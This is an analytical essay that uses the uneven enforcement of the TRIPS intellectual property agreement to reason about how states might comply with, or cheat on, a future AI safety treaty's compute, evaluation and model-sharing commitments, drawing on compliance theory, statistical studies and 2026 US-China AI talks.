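# What the uneven enforcement of the TRIPS agreement suggests about compliance with an AI safety treaty

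## What TRIPS demands, and what an AI safety treaty might demand

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) obliges every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents, copyright, trademarks and other forms of intellectual property. Governments signed it at Marrakesh in April 1994, as part of the package that founded the WTO, and it came into force in January 1995. Its core is a set of minimum standards that each member's law must meet and may exceed. Nearly all members have passed the laws that TRIPS requires, but how hard officials and courts work to apply them varies by country, by provision and by who is asking for enforcement.

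An AI safety treaty would raise a similar problem. Its parties would promise to control what companies, laboratories and agencies do on their own territory, at some disadvantage to themselves, and other parties could directly observe little of whether they did so. As of December 2026, no binding treaty commits strategic rivals to limit AI computing power, test their models or share them, so there is no compliance record to study. TRIPS provides three decades of evidence from a related case. Many of its members have practised selective implementation, carrying out some treaty duties fully and others late, narrowly or in law but not in practice. Any conclusion about AI drawn from that evidence is an inference, and the two subjects differ in ways that could make it wrong.

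### How intellectual property entered the trade talks

Governments had been making treaties about intellectual property for a century before TRIPS. The Paris Convention of 1883 covers patents, trademarks and designs, and the Berne Convention of 1886 covers literary and artistic works. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), founded in 1967 and a United Nations agency since 1974, administers both. *Enforcing TRIPS* (Fukunaga, 2008) explains why American industry wanted something stronger by the 1980s.

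The conventions required little. A member could refuse to patent medicines, or let patents lapse after seven years. Both conventions relied on national treatment, the rule that a state must protect foreigners as well as it protects its own nationals, which does little for a foreign company if the state barely protects anyone. The Paris Convention provided for seizing counterfeits at the border, but a state without such a procedure could instead use whatever remedies its law already offered. Some of the countries that most worried rights holders had not joined. India and Singapore were not members of the Paris Convention, and South Korea and Singapore were not members of the Berne Convention. A government with a complaint could in principle go to the International Court of Justice, but most members of the Paris Convention never accepted the court's jurisdiction over such cases, and no government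 ever used the procedure.

Developed countries first tried to repair this system from inside but failed, partly because WIPO members voted in blocs and developed countries were in the minority. The United States then led a move to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty whose members were negotiating new rules in the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994. GATT members did not vote in blocs, they already included India, South Korea and Singapore, and they actually used the dispute procedure. GATT also allowed bargains across subjects, so developed countries could offer better terms on farm products and textiles in return for intellectual property rules. This is a form of trade linkage, in which one side makes access to its market depend on a promise about something else.

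Developing countries objected that if governments were to strengthen intellectual property protection at all, they should do it in WIPO, and ministers failed to settle the point in December 1988. In April 1989 negotiators set aside the choice of forum and began discussing the substance. The United States was meanwhile threatening some of the objectors with trade penalties. According to Fukunaga, the argument was settled by a Canadian proposal for a new organisation, the future WTO, whose members could not pick and choose among its agreements. A country that refused the intellectual property rules now risked its place in the trading system.

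Fukunaga calls the adoption of TRIPS "universally satisfactory", which is hard to reconcile with that history. Many governments accepted the rules in exchange for something they wanted more. Their signatures are therefore poor evidence that they valued intellectual property protection for its own sake, though their motives for signing do not show whether they later complied.

### The working parts of the agreement

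TRIPS covers seven kinds of right:

- copyright, with the related rights of performers, record producers and broadcasters
- trademarks
- geographical indications, which are names such as Champagne that tie a product to a place
- industrial designs
- patents
- the layouts of integrated circuits
- trade secrets and other undisclosed information

The agreement sets a minimum standard for each of them. Patents must last at least twenty years from the date of filing, and members must offer them in every field of technology, so a government can no longer exclude medicines as a class. Some members received transition periods, which give them extra time before a duty binds. The longest are for the least developed countries (LDCs), the states the UN lists as the poorest.

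A lawyer can check whether a country provides the required twenty-year patent term by reading its statute. The duties on domestic enforcement are looser. Members must give rights holders access to civil or administrative procedures, empower judges to order provisional measures, and let customs officers hold suspected counterfeits. They must also provide criminal penalties for wilful trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale. These procedures must permit "effective action" against infringement.

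Article 41.5 limits what TRIPS requires on enforcement. A member need not build a separate court system for intellectual property, and the enforcement rules do not oblige it to give intellectual property any particular share of its law enforcement resources. A government must still have the required procedures, but if it has few police officers, it may assign them to burglaries before intellectual property cases.

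Members also have to notify their laws to the Council for TRIPS, a committee of all members, and answer other members' questions about them. Fukunaga suggests that this early review resolved many disagreements over statutory wording before they became formal disputes, and that this is one reason the number of cases fell after 2000. But the Council has no inspectors, and it knows only what members choose to tell it about raids, prosecutions and what is sold at market stalls.

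The last part is binding dispute settlement. A government that believes another member has broken TRIPS first asks for consultations, and if those fail it can require a panel to hear the case. Companies cannot bring cases. Under the old GATT procedure, any single government, including the accused one, could block the panel or its report, but the WTO's rules removed that veto. If the losing government does not change its law or practice, the government that brought the case can get permission to suspend trade benefits. In some cases it may cross-retaliate, which means suspending duties under one WTO agreement in response to a breach of another, such as withholding copyright protection in response to an illegal import quota. The procedure weakened in December 2019, when the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, lost its quorum and losing governments became able to stall a case by appealing.

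### Three levels of compliance

Whether a country complies with TRIPS depends on whether one looks at its statutes, at how officials and courts apply them, or at the results. Suppose a parliament makes it a crime to sell counterfeit handbags, with prison terms and heavy fines. The statute complies with TRIPS. But if prosecutors bring six cases a year in a city with thousands of sellers, application of the law is weak, and if a visitor can buy a fake on any main street, the result is poor.

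Fukunaga sorts legal claims under TRIPS along similar lines: claims about the content of statutes, about their application, and about ineffective domestic remedies. Fukunaga argues that WTO dispute settlement can handle complaints about wording but works poorly for complaints about application and remedies. Ineffective remedies and bad results overlap but are not the same, since a court can award generous damages while the stalls stay open.

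Results are also an unreliable measure of what a government has done. Counterfeits may disappear because shoppers lose interest, or multiply even where prosecutors work hard, because smuggling is growing faster than the caseload. TRIPS sets no limit on the number of counterfeits in circulation, so widespread counterfeiting is not itself a breach, but it is a reason to look harder at the other two levels.

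A country can have weak patent protection and still comply with TRIPS. The agreement contains flexibilities, which are provisions that let a member choose how, or how far, to carry out a duty. For example, two governments might each let a local firm make a foreign company's drug without the company's consent. The first uses a flexibility in Article 31 by issuing a compulsory licence, which is allowed on conditions. The firm must normally have tried to get a voluntary licence first, except in an emergency, and the patent owner must receive adequate payment. The second government refuses to patent medicines even though its transition period is over, so it is in breach. The patent owner may lose as much money in one country as in the other, and both countries might well score lower on an index of "patent strength".

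TRIPS does not define "commercial scale", so a government that prosecutes only large sellers of fakes can say it is following the text. A complainant can reply that hardly anyone meets such a high threshold. Until someone with authority interprets the phrase, outsiders cannot easily tell a narrow reading from an evasion, and selective implementation can include both.

### Three promises an AI treaty might contain

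The same distinctions apply to an AI treaty if its promises are specific enough to break. Three kinds of promise matter most in a treaty between rivals. The clauses below are illustrations. Drafts of AI treaties exist, but no treaty with such duties is in force.

A *compute commitment* is a promise to limit the chips and data centres that developers use for AI, declare them, or open them to inspection. For example, a treaty might require each party to declare every data centre with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips and to admit foreign inspectors within thirty days of a request.

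An *evaluation commitment* is a promise to have AI models tested for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and to act on the results. For example, a treaty could bar companies from releasing a new model until an approved laboratory had tested whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon, and require governments to stop the release of any model that failed.

A *model-sharing commitment* is a promise to give other states access to AI models, their weights (the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds them run the model), or related safety methods. A clause might require each party to provide at-cost access to any model that the party has approved for drug discovery to public health laboratories in the other parties' territory.

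| Promise | Statute | Application | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act against counterfeits (TRIPS) | The criminal code punishes commercial counterfeiting | Police raid workshops and prosecutors bring cases | Few fakes are on sale |
| Compute commitment | Operators have a legal duty to declare large data centres | Officials check declarations and admit inspectors | No large data centre stays secret |
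| Evaluation commitment | The law forbids release before testing | Testers get full access and regulators stop models that fail | No model that fails the test is in public use |
| Model-sharing commitment | Export rules permit foreign access | Ministries approve requests on time | Foreign laboratories can run the model and do useful work with it |

A government could meet the requirements in the statute column for all four rows within one parliamentary session. The other columns require staff, money and continuing political will, and are harder for foreigners to observe. A trademark owner can walk through a market, buy a fake and photograph the stall. Nobody can inspect a guarded data centre that way, so a compute commitment would need a kind of verification that TRIPS never had, where verification means a way for one party to check that another is keeping its promises.

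An AI safety treaty would have flexibilities too. Under the compute clause above, a party could build two separate data centres of 9,900 chips each. Its rivals would probably call that cheating, but it would be legal unless the treaty counted linked sites together.

### Where AI diplomacy stands

No government has yet agreed to a clause like these with a rival. By early December 2026, the United States and China had a dialogue, an agreement to set up an incident-reporting channel, and some understandings that officials had described orally. The UN Secretary-General had made a proposal. None of these was a binding, verified treaty.

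The United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue when Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). During the visit they agreed to hold the talks regularly, with another round in November, and to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House and the Chinese State Council issued almost identical announcements, reprinted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. Both say the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither, as reprinted, defines an incident or sets a deadline for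 reporting one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs and a one-page Chinese statement that was light on details. A channel like this is useful in a crisis, but each government decides what to send through it.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations somewhat by saying that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That comes closest to the subject of an evaluation commitment, but the two countries could share methods without promising to test anything. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that preserving American leadership made new guardrails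 unattractive.

Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen, but at most they agreed to write AI rules later. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong, 2026), says Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI security risks, but it mentions no agreement on guardrails. A day later, Trump told reporters at the White House that the two leaders had agreed to work out joint guardrails, according to *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti that gives his words in translation.

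In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described a more specific understanding about weapons. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he applied the bar on autonomy to "major" military actions. Under a treaty, that difference could decide whether a small drone strike was a breach. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

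The two governments have agreed on nothing comparable for computing power. AsiaOne reported that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Such restrictions are imposed by one rival on the other, whereas under a compute commitment each government would accept limits on itself.

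In November, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a broader proposal, calling for a global framework on AI. His call is not binding, and any duties in such a framework would bind only the governments that consented to them. Euronews reported that Trump rejected global regulation at the Shenzhen talks the same month.

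## The view that states comply when breaking the rules costs them trade

One explanation of the uneven TRIPS record is that governments keep the promises that would be expensive to break. The WTO can authorise trade penalties, and large importers such as the United States can impose their own. A country that exports a lot to those importers has more to lose by leaving counterfeiters alone. Political scientists call this the enforcement theory of compliance. If it is right, governments implement treaties selectively, neglecting duties that cost more to carry out than the penalty they expect for ignoring them.

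### Why a good compliance record can mislead

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law and politics observed that states mostly keep their treaties although punishment is rare. They concluded that breaches come from unclear texts, weak administrations and changing circumstances, and that the remedy is consultation and assistance. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance is common and punishment rare, but rejected this account of why breaches happen and how to remedy them.

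Governments seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break, so the treaties that exist are disproportionately easy ones. Downs and colleagues compared treaties to the music that school orchestras choose. In their example, a school board member who favours budget cuts attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that still pays for them. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

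Downs and colleagues model two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent when they do not cooperate. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage, and if one country cheats, the other raises its own tariff for a set number of periods. Deeper cuts benefit both countries, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. A 5 percent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. These figures depend on the preferences that Downs and colleagues assumed, so the more useful result is that deeper promises need heavier penalties. The penalty need not match the harm to the victim, but it must at least cancel out what the cheat gains.

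History partly supports the theory. SALT II, the US-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides had already planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it. Trade commitments did become deeper, and governments strengthened enforcement at the same time by making WTO retaliation nearly automatic.

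The nuclear and conventional arms cuts agreed around the end of the Cold War are harder for the theory to explain, because they were deep but had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier arms production is a poor guide to what the Soviet Union would have built without the agreements. That is plausible, but it shows how much their argument relies on guesses about what states would otherwise have done. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They favor penalties partly because governments know more about using them than about changing one another's preferences.

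TRIPS required much more change from some members than from others. A country that already granted long patents on medicines had little to change, while a country whose drug industry copied foreign medicines had to restrict that industry. A single compliance rate for all members would not show this difference.

### The choice as an inequality

The theory reduces a government's decision about one duty to a comparison. The government complies if

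C < p × L + R

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that another state catches and penalises a breach, L is the resulting loss, and R is the expected loss of reputation. This version leaves out the repeated moves of the tariff model but adds the chance that a breach goes unpunished.

A hypothetical country exports clothing and has many workshops that make counterfeit shoes. TRIPS requires it to pass and apply a law against commercial counterfeiting. The figures in the table are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

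| Duty and circumstances | C | p | L | R | p × L + R | Does the government comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the law | 10 | 90% | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | Yes |
| Raid the workshops | 300 | 20% | 1,000 | 50 | 250 | No |
| Raid them, when foreigners have better evidence | 300 | 30% | 1,000 | 50 | 350 | Yes |
| Raid them, when more exports are at risk | 300 | 20% | 1,500 | 50 | 350 | Yes |
| Raid them, when investors care more about reputation | 300 | 20% | 1,000 | 120 | 320 | Yes |
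| Raid them, when foreign aid pays for police | 200 | 20% | 1,000 | 50 | 250 | Yes |

In the first two rows, the government passes the law but does not enforce it against the workshops, because a missing law is much easier to prove than neglect by the police.

Detection matters because the expected loss from breaking the rules is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If the chance of a penalty for ignoring the workshops fell to 1 percent, the threatened loss would have to exceed $25 billion to change the government's decision. Few importers would carry out such a large threat over shoes.

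The chance that a breach is punished also depends on whether anyone is willing to respond once it is detected. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 percent larger than announced. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from responding to those they knew about or suspected. Governments may also be reluctant to impose trade penalties, because a tariff hurts buyers in their own country. Downs and colleagues suspect that leaders deliberately keep penalties moderate because they expect to want to break the rules themselves one day, for instance in a recession.

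Governments can sometimes make violations more likely to be caught by changing what the rules require. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which reduced the need for discharges. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

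### Pressure outside the WTO

A government with a large market can threaten penalties without waiting for a WTO panel. According to Downs and colleagues, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT between 1974 and 1994.

The United States' main instrument for intellectual property is the annual Special 301 review, in which the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) identifies countries that it judges to deny adequate protection of intellectual property or fair market access to Americans who rely on it. A country can fail this test without breaking TRIPS, so even lawful use of a TRIPS flexibility can attract American pressure. The mildest listing is the Watch List, followed by the Priority Watch List. The worst offenders become Priority Foreign Countries, and USTR then has thirty days to decide whether to open an investigation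 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which can lead to tariffs.

In April 2026, USTR (2026) listed 26 of the more than 100 trading partners it had reviewed. It put six on the Priority Watch List, including China and India, and nineteen on the Watch List. Vietnam became the only Priority Foreign Country, and the first in thirteen years, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Returns to Special 301 Report’s Watch List for First Time* (2026). The European Union's return to the Watch List, for the first time since 2006, shows how far the US criteria for listing can depart from TRIPS compliance. One American complaint was that Europe's protection of regional product names conflicted with earlier American trademarks.

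Companies supply much of the evidence. The International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), which represents American copyright industries, says in its *Special 301 Report* that it nominated nineteen countries for the 2026 lists. It also describes working year-round with local industry representatives and American embassies. The chance of detecting copyright piracy, at least, therefore depends heavily on firms that have a reason to look for it.

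Vietnam's case shows how trade pressure works and why its effects are hard to measure. A month after the listing, Vietnam's foreign ministry promised stronger protection and enforcement, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam committed to IP protection amid US Section 301 probe* (2026). The response was prompt, but a promise is easy to make. USTR opened an investigation with a deadline of 29 November. In early November, companies and trade groups were still divided over tariffs and USTR had not proposed a rate, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-Vietnam IP Probe Nears Deadline as Companies and Trade Groups Split* (2026). USTR then moved the deadline to early 2027, Newsroom America reported.

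The United States proposed a separate tariff of up to 35 percent on Vietnamese goods, which would fall to 20 percent if the two countries reached a trade agreement. VietNamNet's *US proposes additional tariffs of up to 35% on Vietnamese goods* (2026) attributes these figures to Vietnam's trade ministry. In the inequality, L is the additional loss from breaking one particular promise. If Vietnam expects high tariffs whatever it does about counterfeits, the intellectual property case adds little to L, but if better enforcement helps it win the lower rate, it has a much stronger incentive to comply.

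The United States has also threatened to withdraw the lower tariffs it offered developing countries under the Generalized System of Preferences. *The Influence of Preferential Trade Agreements on the Implementation of Intellectual Property* (Biadgleng and Maur, 2011) describes these preferences and Section 301 as the tools Washington used before it began writing intellectual property rules into trade agreements.

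Trade agreements in which a few countries give each other better market access than WTO rules require often contain TRIPS-plus clauses, which demand more than TRIPS or remove some of its flexibilities. For example, TRIPS generally requires at least fifty years of copyright protection, while the agreement between the United States and Peru requires seventy. Biadgleng and Maur found that these agreements led developing countries to make real changes to their laws, institutions and procedures. The richer partner often kept a formal or informal right to oversee what happened after signature, which raises the chance that it will notice a breach. The newest American version is a series of Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. In *Special 301 Report*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Denson (2026) counts their intellectual property clauses among the administration's main new tools.

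The texts of trade agreements reflect differences in bargaining power. In *Connecting regimes*, Elsig, Lee and colleagues examined nearly 500 trade agreements concluded between 1992 and 2018. They scored each reference to another intellectual property treaty from one (a mention) to three (a commitment to join it). Links to TRIPS and the WIPO conventions were especially common in agreements between rich and developing countries. Influential developing countries obtained references to treaties they preferred, such as the Convention on Biological Diversity, but those references tended to be weaker. The results support the idea that rich states use market access to obtain the promises they want, but they do not measure whether those promises were kept.

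### Two statistical tests

Cardwell and Ghazalian, two Canadian agricultural economists, tested whether this pressure changes national law. Their first study, *The Effects of the TRIPS Agreement on International Protection of Intellectual Property*, compared 59 countries in 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005, for a total of 236 observations. They measured protection with an index of patent strength that runs from zero to five and awards points for features such as the length of patents, the range of products covered and the availability of legal remedies. They removed the small credit that the index gives for belonging to TRIPS, so that membership would not automatically raise a country's score.

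They then estimated how much higher a country scored once TRIPS bound it, allowing for income, education, researchers per head, quality of government, trade as a share of the economy, and the general upward trend in scores. In developing countries, being bound by TRIPS was associated with a score 0.56 points higher. In developed countries, the estimate was 0.15 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate may be smaller in developed countries because their laws already resembled TRIPS, but the two estimates are imprecise enough that chance could explain the difference.

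The estimates were statistically significant in three regions, at 0.92 points in Central and South America, 0.63 in North Africa and the Middle East, and 0.36 in Asia. The estimates for Europe, North America, Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa were not statistically significant. Cardwell and Ghazalian suggest that governments in the three regions with significant estimates feared losing exports to rich countries. Mexico, for instance, sent 70 percent of its exports to the United States in 1990.

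This first study did not measure that fear. It measured each country's imports and exports with the whole world and found that they had no significant effect on patent strength. Cardwell and Ghazalian themselves called the link with export dependence anecdotal and said a proper test would need data on which countries trade with each other. South Africa also fits that link poorly. It depended on exports to developed countries but showed no significant response, though one country is weak evidence either way.

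Cardwell and Ghazalian's second study, *The TRIPS Agreement as a Coercive Threat* (2012), separated the strength of a country's trade ties with developed countries from the amount of trade it stood to lose through cross-retaliation for a TRIPS breach. Their first study had not distinguished the two. A country might sell a great deal to Europe but mostly oil, which Europe would be reluctant to tax, so it would stand to lose only a modest amount of trade despite its strong ties.

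Trade ties with developed countries and TRIPS itself were both important determinants of intellectual property protection. Vulnerability to cross-retaliation was significant in some regions but not in others. Cardwell and Ghazalian concluded that the threat of retaliation was "just one important determinant" of protection.

The studies support a loose version of the enforcement theory better than a strict one. Countries that trade closely with rich countries tend to have stronger patent law, but the penalty that the WTO can authorise does not consistently explain why. American pressure through Special 301 could explain part of this link, because it works through trade ties and needs no WTO ruling. Influences that involve no threat could also explain part of it.

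### Other explanations for the same figures

Countries that trade heavily with rich states also tend to have more foreign investors, more exporters with their own brands and more lawyers trained in foreign commercial law. Any of these could lead to stronger patent laws even if no importer threatened a tariff. Cardwell and Ghazalian controlled for several differences between countries, and their first study found that education, research and quality of government were all associated with stronger protection. But no set of controls can cover everything that leads a country both to trade with Europe and to adopt European-style law.

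A government that already plans to strengthen its patent office may be more willing to sign a trade agreement that requires it. In that case, the agreement reflects the government's earlier decision as much as it causes the change. Biadgleng and Maur relied on striking examples because little information existed about what countries did after signing, and they considered the agreements' effect on standards in practice still unproven.

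Another weakness is that the dependent variable, the patent index, scores legislation, so a legal remedy earns points whether or not any court has granted it. The studies are therefore good evidence that laws changed but weak evidence about policing or the sale of fakes. The inequality predicts that trade pressure will work better on statutes than on enforcement. The existing statistics can confirm that it works on statutes, but they leave its effect on enforcement largely untested.

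Special 301 listings are a closer measure of how countries apply their laws, but they reflect American priorities. Peru, Mexico and Canada have all signed trade agreements with the United States that contain extensive intellectual property rules, and all three were on the 2026 Watch List. This could mean that trade pressure achieves less in practice than on paper, or that the United States keeps raising its demands. USTR moved Argentina and Mexico to the milder Watch List in 2026, citing improved policies, which would be consistent with the threat having worked. But USTR both makes the complaints and decides whether countries have improved, and it was negotiating trade agreements at the same time.

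### What the theory predicts for an AI treaty

If the enforcement theory is right, strategic rivals would probably begin with a shallow AI treaty. They might agree to a ceiling on computing power that neither planned to reach, or to tests that their leading companies already ran. Compliance would be high, but it would provide little evidence about whether the same governments would obey a limit that forced them to shut down a data centre. To judge the treaty, an observer would have to compare its terms with what each side had planned before signing.

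With deeper promises, governments would carry out the visible parts first. Under an evaluation commitment, both sides would pass testing laws on time, but either might give its testers too few staff or too little access if foreigners could not tell. Cheating on a compute commitment could be worth more. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a secret data centre is worth $100 billion to a government and that the chance of being caught and penalised is 10 percent. Leaving reputation aside, the penalty would have to exceed $1 trillion to deter it. If better verification raised the chance to 80 percent, a penalty of just over $125 billion would be enough. When cheating is worth this much, improving detection is likely to be more realistic than threatening ever larger penalties.

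The theory also implies that the treaty would constrain small states more than great powers. A country that imports its chips and sells most of its goods to one large market is easy to penalise. The United States and China can each retaliate, as their tariff disputes have shown, so either would hurt itself by carrying out a threat against the other. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and those existing restrictions cannot deter a new breach, although an offer to relax them could reward compliance.

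Rivals would have one other penalty, which is to stop complying themselves, as the injured side does in the tariff model. This requires no court or trade linkage. But a government that answered a secret training run by starting its own would also increase the danger that led it to sign the treaty, so its rival might doubt that it would retaliate.

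## The view that states fall short for lack of time and means

The managerial theory of compliance, which Downs and colleagues rejected, treats most treaty breaches as problems for the parties to manage together. A government can break a treaty without considering the penalty. If it has too few patent examiners, for example, threatening it with a tariff does not provide more.

Chayes and Chayes (1993) gave this view its best-known form in *On Compliance*. They accept that some governments cheat on purpose, and they keep coercion in reserve for egregious cases, but they think such cases are rare. Their position is more careful than the one Downs attributes to the view's adherents in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant.

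### Breaches that nobody planned

Neither school can prove its starting point, as Chayes and Chayes admit. For example, Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to convert that record into a compliance rate. Chayes and Chayes assume that states are inclined to comply, partly because officials save effort by following an existing rule instead of constantly reassessing its disadvantages, and partly because most officials feel some obligation to obey the law. They also argue that governments shape a treaty to suit their interests before they sign it. That argument is weak for TRIPS because many developing countries accepted the agreement to gain market access and avoid American penalties.

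If states are inclined to comply, ambiguity in treaties is one reason they often fall short. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was arguable whether that counted as the edge. The Reagan administration checked its tests of space-based missile defences against classified rules that no Soviet lawyer had seen, and concluded that it was complying. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis.

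States also fall short because they lack the means to comply. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments conduct such tests. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide is harder to keep, because power companies and drivers produce the emissions and the government needs regulations, scientists and inspectors to limit them. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of the member states had fully reported their consumption of them. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. TRIPS resembles the sulphur promise, because private firms and traders do most of the copying it targets.

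Reform also takes time, so a snapshot of compliance in any one year can mislead.

Chayes and Chayes call their main remedy "jawboning". The other parties ask a state to explain its conduct and help it with any genuine difficulty, until it has no excuse left and must either comply or openly defy the treaty. Their best example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. Soviet officials said for years that it tracked objects in space, but they eventually acknowledged the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. But the United States had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the dispute, so persuasion was not the only pressure on them.

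### The timetable and its extensions

TRIPS negotiators expected reform to be slow and gave poorer members more time. *After the second extension of the transition period for LDCs* (Hold and Mercurio, 2013) traces the deadlines up to 2013, and *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1 for Least Developed Country* (Council for TRIPS, 2021) contains the latest one.

| Members | Duties | Deadline |
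|---|---|---|
| All | Equal treatment of foreigners | 1 January 1996 |
| Developed countries | The whole agreement | 1 January 1996 |
| Developing countries and former planned economies | Most of the agreement | 1 January 2000 |
| Developing countries | Product patents in fields that their law had not covered, such as medicines | 1 January 2005 |
| LDCs | Most of the agreement | 1 January 2006, later moved to 1 July 2013, 1 July 2021 and 1 July 2034 |

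Members had some duties even during their transition periods. They had to treat foreign nationals at least as well as their own ("national treatment"), as in the older conventions, and could not favour one foreign country's nationals over another's. A developing country that did not yet patent medicines or farm chemicals also had to accept patent applications for them and hold them in a "mailbox" until it did. *Patent Rights in the Pharmaceutical Area and Their Enforcement* (Geuze, 1998) dates this duty from 1 January 1995, the day the agreement came into force. The mailbox preserved each application's filing date, so an invention from 1996 could still count as new in 2005. If the product won marketing approval in the meantime, its owner could receive exclusive marketing rights for up to five years. India's failure to set up a proper mailbox led to an early WTO ruling against it.

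TRIPS also barred developing countries from using the waiting period to make their laws less consistent with the agreement. This "no roll-back" rule did not originally apply to LDCs. Members imposed it on them in 2005 as part of the first general extension, then dropped it for them in 2013. Since then, LDCs have only had to "express their determination" to preserve and continue their progress.

WTO members set the length of each extension more by bargaining than by estimating the work involved. In 2005 LDCs asked for fifteen years, developed countries offered five, and they settled on seven and a half. In 2013 LDCs asked to be exempt for as long as they remained LDCs, but got eight years. The 2021 decision added thirteen more, or less for any country that leaves the LDC category sooner, and it allows LDCs to ask again. The South Centre (2021), an intergovernmental organisation of developing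 countries, regretted that the decision fell short of what LDCs had requested. Medicines have had a separate timetable since 2001, when ministers in Doha exempted LDCs from having to grant patents on them until 2016, and members extended that exemption in 2015.

The general deadline for LDCs has moved by twenty-eight and a half years in total. LDCs do not have to adopt a patent law before that deadline, so lacking one does not count as non-compliance.

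### Fifty-three countries against the deadline

Developing countries had a firm deadline in 2000, which makes them a better test. In *How compliant are developing countries with their TRIPS obligations?*, Hamdan-Livramento (2009) tracked the laws of 53 countries from 1994 to 2007. Seven were LDCs and a few were high-income economies, such as Singapore. The study drew on governments' submissions to the WTO, the WTO's trade reviews, a WIPO database of laws and, where possible, consultations with legal experts.

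The resulting index runs from zero to seven, with one point for each kind of intellectual property in TRIPS. A country earns the point when its law protects that kind of property as TRIPS defines it and for at least the required term. Three of the points are divisible:

- Copyright earns a third of a point each for protecting computer programs, rental rights, and the rights of performers, record producers and broadcasters.
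- Patents earn a third each for the twenty-year term, for covering medicines and farm chemicals, and for protecting plant varieties.
- Undisclosed information earns half a point for trade secrets and half for test data that companies submit to regulators.

For example, a country would score two-thirds of a point for patents if its patents lasted twenty years and covered medicines and farm chemicals, but it had no protection for plant varieties. The other four kinds are scored all or nothing, so a country whose trademark law covered goods but not services would score zero for trademarks.

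Almost every country used its transition period, and many overran it. The paper's abstract says that "some" missed the 2000 deadline, but its results section says "most". Five countries scored at least five points in 1995, and 27 did in 2000. About half of the sample was therefore still well short of full compliance in the year of the deadline, although only the seven LDCs had longer to comply.

Income was a poor guide to which countries complied with TRIPS first, which suggests that lack of means was not the main obstacle. South Africa, Morocco and Côte d'Ivoire were the only African countries in the sample to comply fully by 2000, and they came from three different income groups. Across the whole sample, the correlation between a country's compliance score and its income per head was only 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hamdan-Livramento concludes that the treaty drove reform more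 than economic development did.

In the same table, the correlation between income and score among low-income countries alone was 0.58, which gives the managerial theory more support. Money may therefore matter most in the poorest countries. But these correlations pool fourteen years of data, and incomes and scores could both have risen over that time for unrelated reasons.

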